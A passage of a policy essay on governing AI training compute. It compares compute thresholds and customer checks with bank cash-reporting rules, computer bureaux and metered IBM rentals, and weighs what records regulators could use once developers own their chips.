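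The offence gave prosecutors a way to punish splitting, but it also caught many people who were not hiding a crime. A shopkeeper may deposit less than $10,000 at a time because an insurance policy covers only that much cash, or to avoid paperwork. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of IRS seizures for structuring and found that the money had come from a legal source in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Nobody knows how much structuring banks missed, so the number of cases is poor evidence of how well the law deterred it.

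The reports are also expensive. The Treasury received more than 20 million of them in the 2023 financial year. Their share of banks' compliance costs is hard to isolate. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of $56.7 billion for the United States and Canada combined in 2022, but that figure covers all work against financial crime and comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

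An offence of splitting compute would be worth copying, since without it a developer could divide a run among four companies and truthfully say that none had exceeded the threshold. Prosecutors should have to prove that the purpose was to evade the threshold, so that the offence does not catch a company that uses two clouds in case one fails. Purpose would be easier to prove than in a shopkeeper's case, because a split training run takes dozens of engineers and months of planning. That leaves messages and documents behind, and some of the engineers may object.

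Cash is also much easier to split than a training run. Two deposits of $9,000 are worth the same as one of $18,000, but two half-sized training runs do not add up to a large model unless the sites keep exchanging results. A person can also make a deposit in ten minutes. These differences suggest that splitting would be rarer in AI than in banking, though one split training run that escaped notice could matter far more than one unreported deposit.

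### What small customers can do openly

A small customer with nothing to hide can now undertake a large training run. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began one with donated compute and published its progress live. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one piece of text, and was to be trained on 18 trillion tokens (short fragments of text).

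Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is therefore:

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Open Athena's public project comes to a quarter of the lower threshold. One block of 758 H100s could complete it in 96 days, for about $3.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider that saw only usage records could not distinguish the project from one of 43 hidden parts of a frontier run, but it could ask what the work was for, and Open Athena could easily answer.

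Adapting a finished model is cheaper still. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can continue the training. Training the Marin model on another 50 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about three days on 64 H100s, and cost less than $10,000. Almost all of the resulting model's ability would come from the original training run, which the customer did not pay for and which appears nowhere in the customer's records.

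Later training can add a lot of ability, too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared published models that had started from the same underlying quality, measured by how well they predicted text before further training. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best published models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent), so roughly half the improvement did not depend on a better starting model. Some of that improvement may have needed a lot of compute, especially where developers used reinforcement learning, but a threshold for the original training would not have covered that compute.

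Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread out than the original training, because many computers can produce answers separately while a smaller group updates the model. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect, a decentralised training company, used more than 800 computers this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

A large organisation can remain a small customer without splitting a large job into small rentals. Heim and Egan describe a Chinese developer that rents American chips only for minor tasks, which frees its own chips at home for training. They suggested that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much compute providers rent to each region. These figures would reflect a rise in small rentals from one country even if no single customer crossed a threshold. They would not identify the developer, but they might help officials decide where to investigate.

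### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement.

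Anthropic therefore did not need to split these training runs to keep them below 10^26. This weakens the case for that threshold more than any method of evasion does, because a threshold meant for frontier training missed some frontier models from a company that wasn't trying to avoid it. McCandlish said that reliance on 10^26 had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. It expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes its training is more efficient.

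The news alarmed some supporters of compute monitoring. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as the original training, and called them really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that recent improvements let a developer match an older model with about a third of the compute. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now take 10^26, and another improvement of that size would cut that to about 3 × 10^25.

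Counting a customer's total use offsets some of this, because the total includes experiments. If total use is two to four times the final run, as Egan and Heim suggested, a developer whose final run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP used between 1 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A customer check that began at 10^26 FLOP would probably still have covered that developer, though a legal duty attached to a single run would not.

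A lower threshold also makes splitting harder. The 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP run used in earlier examples is below a threshold of 10^26, so it doesn't need to be split. To stay below a threshold of 10^25, it would have to be split among at least four separate customers, each paying $12 million. But a threshold of 10^25 also covers anyone who spends $14 million on a single run. The threshold for currency reports stayed at $10,000 while prices rose, so banks reported more and more ordinary transactions. A fixed compute threshold will likewise cover more ordinary customers as compute gets cheaper, and capable models will increasingly fall below it as algorithms improve.

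Measuring the model itself would not remove the need for a provider's usage records. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov's result suggests that this omission is large. A compute provider would also have to run the customer's model to measure its loss, which would require access to the content record. A government would therefore have to get the figure from the developer, and would still need the provider's usage records to find developers that had not reported.

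## From rented to owned machines, then and now

A provider's usage records stop when the customer moves its work to its own machine. Many bureau customers made this move, including Ford, which bought LEO computers, and bureaux often helped them prepare for it.

### Testing programs before the computer arrived

In the late 1970s the British manufacturer ICL was persuading firms that used its older computers to move to its new 2900 series. A firm had to convert its programs and test them on a 2900 before it could rely on one, but ICL no longer offered testing time. According to INPUT's 1978 survey of bureaux with ICL machines, the firm then had to either buy a bigger computer than it needed or go to a bureau.

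Computel, a bureau in Bracknell, sold "workshop" time on a 2960, a model in ICL's 2900 series. Firms that had ordered a 2900 could write and test their programs there before delivery, for £150 an hour at busy times and £100 an hour otherwise. ICL had orders for just over 200 machines worth £250 million in total, or about £1.2 million each. A hundred hours of testing at the higher rate cost a little over 1 per cent of the average price of a machine.

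Some firms had reason to keep using a bureau after their own computer arrived. About 80 per cent of firms with ICL's smaller 2900s ran their old programs through an emulator, software that makes a new computer behave like an old one. The emulator could not run at the same time as the new operating system, so firms usually gave each its own shift. ICL itself thought it cheaper to test new programs at a bureau than to buy a machine big enough to run old programs and test new ones at the same time.

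A bureau's log for such a customer would have recorded a few months of testing and then nothing. An official could not have told from the log whether the customer had abandoned the project or taken delivery of a computer, but could have found out from ICL's order book.

AI developers can also move from rented to owned machines. Anthropic has rented TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Code that a developer has tested on rented TPUs should run with few changes on TPUs it owns. If the developer then trained on its own TPUs, the cloud provider's records would cover the tests but not the training run, and the chip seller's records would be the best evidence that the developer was able to do the training run.

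### When a machine of one's own paid

In the mid-1960s General Electric sold 25 hours a month on a shared computer for $350, according to Time. Renting a whole computer normally cost $13,000 a month, enough to buy about 930 shared hours at $14 each. A month has only about 730 hours, so one person at one terminal could never have used enough to justify renting a whole machine. A firm with a working month of 176 hours would have needed five or six terminals in use all day to justify it.

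The real break-even point was higher, because a firm with its own computer also had to pay operators and find a room for it. But an hour at a terminal gave the customer only a share of the computer's processing time, so a firm with long jobs that needed the whole machine would have found the shared hours a worse bargain than they appear at $14.

Earlier examples used a rental price of $2 per hour for each AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides a rough check. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget of about $17 billion. During 2025, its capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If it averaged a million, OpenAI used 8.8 billion chip-hours at about $1.90 each. OpenAI is an enormous customer, and small ones probably pay more.

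Suppose that buying an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, and that power, repairs and staff cost another 40 cents an hour. These two figures are assumptions. The buyer recovers the purchase price from the rent it no longer pays:

| Rental price per hour | Saving per hour of use | Hours to recover $40,000 | Time if the chip never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
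| $2 | $1.60 | 25,000 | 2.9 years |
| $5 | $4.60 | 8,700 | 1 year |

The training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days costs $48 million on rented chips at $2 an hour. Buying the chips would cost $400 million, and the developer would need more than ten such runs to recover the money. By then faster chips would probably have lowered the rent for old ones, which makes buying riskier than it appears from the table.

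A developer with only one run to do should therefore rent. A developer that always has another run waiting, or millions of users to serve between runs, may do better to buy. If it buys, checks on rental customers will miss the developer that an overseer most wants to watch. A shortage of capital may keep it renting. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, which would have cost nearly $48 billion at $40,000 each.

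### Accounting moved in-house but payroll stayed

Small computers made ownership affordable for ordinary firms in the 1970s and 1980s, and bureaux lost customers at different rates. At a meeting of bureau founders recorded by the Computer History Museum (2010), two put their usual losses at 5 or 6 per cent a year. John Rollins, whose bureau served associations, lost no clients for seven years, then 10 to 15 per cent a year once minicomputers appeared. Stu Miller's Nashville bureau was at one point losing half its customers. Miller said the bureau could do the work for less than its customers could, "until they got to a certain size".

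Convenience mattered as well as cost. The trade monthly EDP Analyzer (1977) considered batch work at a bureau economical but slow. It said that deliveries were unreliable and that firms needed printouts to answer queries. A firm with its own computer could look up a customer's balance while the customer was on the telephone.

INPUT's *Service Versus Systems for Small Organizations* (1984) reported that most small American organisations had by then brought billing, stock control and general ledgers in-house, but still sent out payroll and work specific to their industry. INPUT telephoned 88 firms, 50 of which used an outside service. More than 90 per cent of these 50 used it for payroll, and fewer than 30 per cent used it for accounting.

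The sample was small and did not distinguish firms that had left a bureau from firms that had always kept their ledgers by hand. But INPUT also interviewed managers at service centres, and its European edition, *Service Versus Systems for Small Organisations in Europe*, reached a similar conclusion.

The average user paid $305 a month for outside services and expected to buy a system that would cost $514 a month over five years, so the firms that planned to buy computers were not doing it to save money on their existing work. INPUT thought buyers would also put new work on their machines, and called the lure of owning a computer "irresistible". About 30 per cent of respondents planned to buy a computer, but only 12 per cent expected to stop using a payroll service within five years.

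Automatic Data Processing (ADP) gave its customers a reason to stay. It had begun automating payrolls in 1957 and leased its first computer in 1962, according to ADP's *How digitizing payroll set the scene for a cashless society*. By 1984 it also filed its customers' payroll tax reports, and in many cases it paid the penalty if a report was late. An employer that bought a computer and a payroll program would have had to file the reports itself and pay any late penalties. ADP profited too, because it could use the tax money it held until payment was due.

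Bureaux found it harder to keep customers who were only buying machine time. Haigh, who attended the founders' meeting, observed that selling time was "too generic" to be a good business, and that the bureaux that survived had found niches where they sold a service. Most compute providers today sell something close to machine time, so a developer that switches to its own chips loses little else.

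A provider could follow ADP's approach by filing a developer's reports with a regulator and accepting the penalty for late ones. The developer might then keep using this service after moving to its own cluster, which would let the provider learn about runs on machines it did not own. The provider would learn only what the developer chose to declare, just as ADP depended on employers' figures.

### Meters and connections on the customer's premises

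IBM used meters to count the hours of use on computers it rented to customers, which stood in the customers' buildings. The rent for a 1401 covered 176 hours a month, according to Jim Strickland's recollections for the Computer History Museum. Each month the customer wrote down the meter readings, took the difference and paid for any hours above 176.

For example, a customer that paid $6,000 a month and ran its machine for 276 hours owed for 100 extra hours. The basic rent came to $34 an hour. If the extra hours cost 40 per cent of that, the bill for them was about $1,360.

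The meter ran only while the processor was executing instructions and stopped while the machine waited for an operator, so it measured work done more accurately than elapsed time would have. Customers took their own readings and could have understated them, but IBM's engineers, who had a key that switched recording to a second meter, might have noticed when they visited to maintain the machines.

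IBM collected the readings for billing and no longer needed them once the billing changed. In the late 1960s, leasing companies began buying IBM computers and renting them to users for less than IBM charged. IBM responded in 1971 with a fixed-term plan that dropped the charge for extra hours, and no government required it to keep counting them.

ADP also stayed in contact with customers' machines, but to provide support. In 1984 it offered the ADP 586, a computer that did the processing on the customer's premises, with a communications link through which ADP could provide training and fix faults. The ADP 586 cost $1,200 a month, four times what INPUT's average respondent spent on outside services, and INPUT doubted that small firms would soon be able to afford it. The link could have carried usage figures too, but INPUT mentions only support.

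Jim Houtz's company, which served doctors, also put minicomputers on its customers' premises. Houtz thought the business would have been "decimated" without this change. The clinics handled appointments and daily accounts themselves, then sent their insurance claims to the company every week. It converted each claim into one of about 400 formats that insurers required. The company no longer had a record of everything a clinic did, but it still received the claims.

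### Checks built into AI chips

An AI chip could report data about its use or location after it is sold, much as a rented 1401 reported its use through a meter. Proposals differ on whether the chip should provide proof of its location or record how much work it does.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 30 milliseconds.

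A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a poor connection can also cause one. The method is therefore better at confirming that an honest owner's chips are in Malaysia than at proving that they have been smuggled out. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for location checks on advanced chips sold abroad.

A location check would help test the suspicion that Megaspeed's chips went to China, but it would not detect the renting that BIS restricted in November 2026, because a Chinese developer can use chips that never leave Malaysia. To detect such renting, an overseer would need to know who is using the chips, and it cannot get a customer's name from the chip.

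A usage report would be closer to IBM's meter, with each chip signing the totals from its counters and sending them to an overseer. In the run on 10,000 chips, each would report about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the 100 days. A chip that spent the same period answering users' questions could report a similar figure. The overseer would have to add up the totals for all the chips in a cluster, and the sum, like a cloud bill, would give only an upper limit on the compute used in any training run.

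Both kinds of check depend on the owner leaving the chip connected and not tampering with it. IBM had some protection against this because it owned the 1401 and could take it back. A company that has sold a chip has less influence, although it could withhold updates or the next generation of chips. Usage reports also reveal commercially valuable information, so developers would probably resist them more than location checks.

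### Who owns the chips that AI developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used. It estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, converting every kind of chip into the number of H100s with the same speed:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Almost all rented |
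| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX's own |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48 per cent of the total. Customer checks by cloud providers would therefore have covered roughly half of the total compute and missed most of the rest. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

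Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. An overseer could reach most AI chips through these five companies, but Google and Meta use many of theirs to train their own models.

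SpaceX first owned machines for its own use and now rents some of them out. Its AI business, formerly xAI, was the only frontier developer that Epoch AI listed separately as a chip owner in April 2026. By September, SpaceX was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Some British bureaux had started the same way. In 1978, a quarter of the bureaux with ICL machines had begun as the computing departments of large companies. One, Compower, still earned 70 per cent of its revenue from the National Coal Board. Under a rule requiring providers to check their customers, SpaceX would have to investigate Anthropic but not its own AI division, even if both used the same building.

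Anthropic is combining cancellable and long-term commitments for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors traced its contracts through other companies' filings in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. It has also taken a 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky with about 401 megawatts of power, which TeraWulf, the owner, is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028.

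The Kentucky site is large enough to matter by itself. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 401 megawatts would power about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight days.

Another arrangement falls between renting and owning. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys TPUs from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors describes one such company with about $35 billion of debt, while Forkast counts $71 billion across several. The leasing companies of the 1960s also bought computers from the manufacturer and rented them to users, which reduced IBM's involvement with the machines. The legal owner of the TPUs needs to know that Anthropic is paying but has no obvious need to know what the chips are doing. A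 rule that required "the owner" of a cluster to keep records could therefore apply to a company with no useful records.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). Of this, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be cancelled, and some payments run until 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

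These commitments show that Anthropic expects to need compute continuously for many years, which is when buying is most likely to cost less than renting. They include leases as well as purchases, so they do not show that Anthropic is about to become an owner. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI is also interested in investing in its own compute.

### Oversight of a developer that owns its cluster

Once a developer owns its chips and runs them in its own building, no provider bills it for chip-hours, so its own logs become the only detailed record of usage. It still has duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but officials have less outside evidence to check its reports against.

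The United States briefly planned to fill this gap. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they rented it out. Export controls do not fill the gap, because they do not cover chips that an American developer installs in the United States.

Other companies would still hold partial records:

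| Record | Who holds it | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmaker or server supplier | How many chips the developer bought, and when |
| Electricity use | Power company or landlord | Roughly how hard the whole site is working |
| Loans and leases | Banks and leasing companies | How much the developer is spending, and often where |
| Accounts of listed companies | Securities regulators and the public | Total spending and large contracts |

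Electricity records are the closest substitute for a provider's usage record. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips draws about 11 megawatts, or about 26,000 megawatt-hours over 100 days. A developer that claimed its cluster had stood idle would have trouble explaining that bill. But the bill would be much the same if the chips had been serving users instead of training a model. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, so even an accurate figure for a whole site could be twice what went into research. A developer with its own generators would buy fuel and have no electricity bill.

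Sales records are better for finding owners. A shell company can rent 10,000 chips and disappear after 100 days, but a buyer has to take delivery and find a building with enough power. Resale weakens this evidence because the chipmaker may not know where its chips are after two resales. A register of large clusters would help if it required each new owner to report the transfer, as vehicle registers do.

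Under a rule like the IRS's, a developer would keep logging its large runs after moving to its own cluster, and an official could check the log against chip purchases and power bills instead of cloud invoices. This check would catch a developer that had left out most of its computing, but probably not one that reported the right total and described a training run as service to users.

To catch that, inspectors would need access to the cluster itself, like the access bank examiners have to a bureau. No American law gives an AI regulator such access to a developer's data centre. With it, inspectors could compare job schedules with the developer's declarations and question the engineers who ran the jobs. They might learn more that way than a provider of bare machines does.
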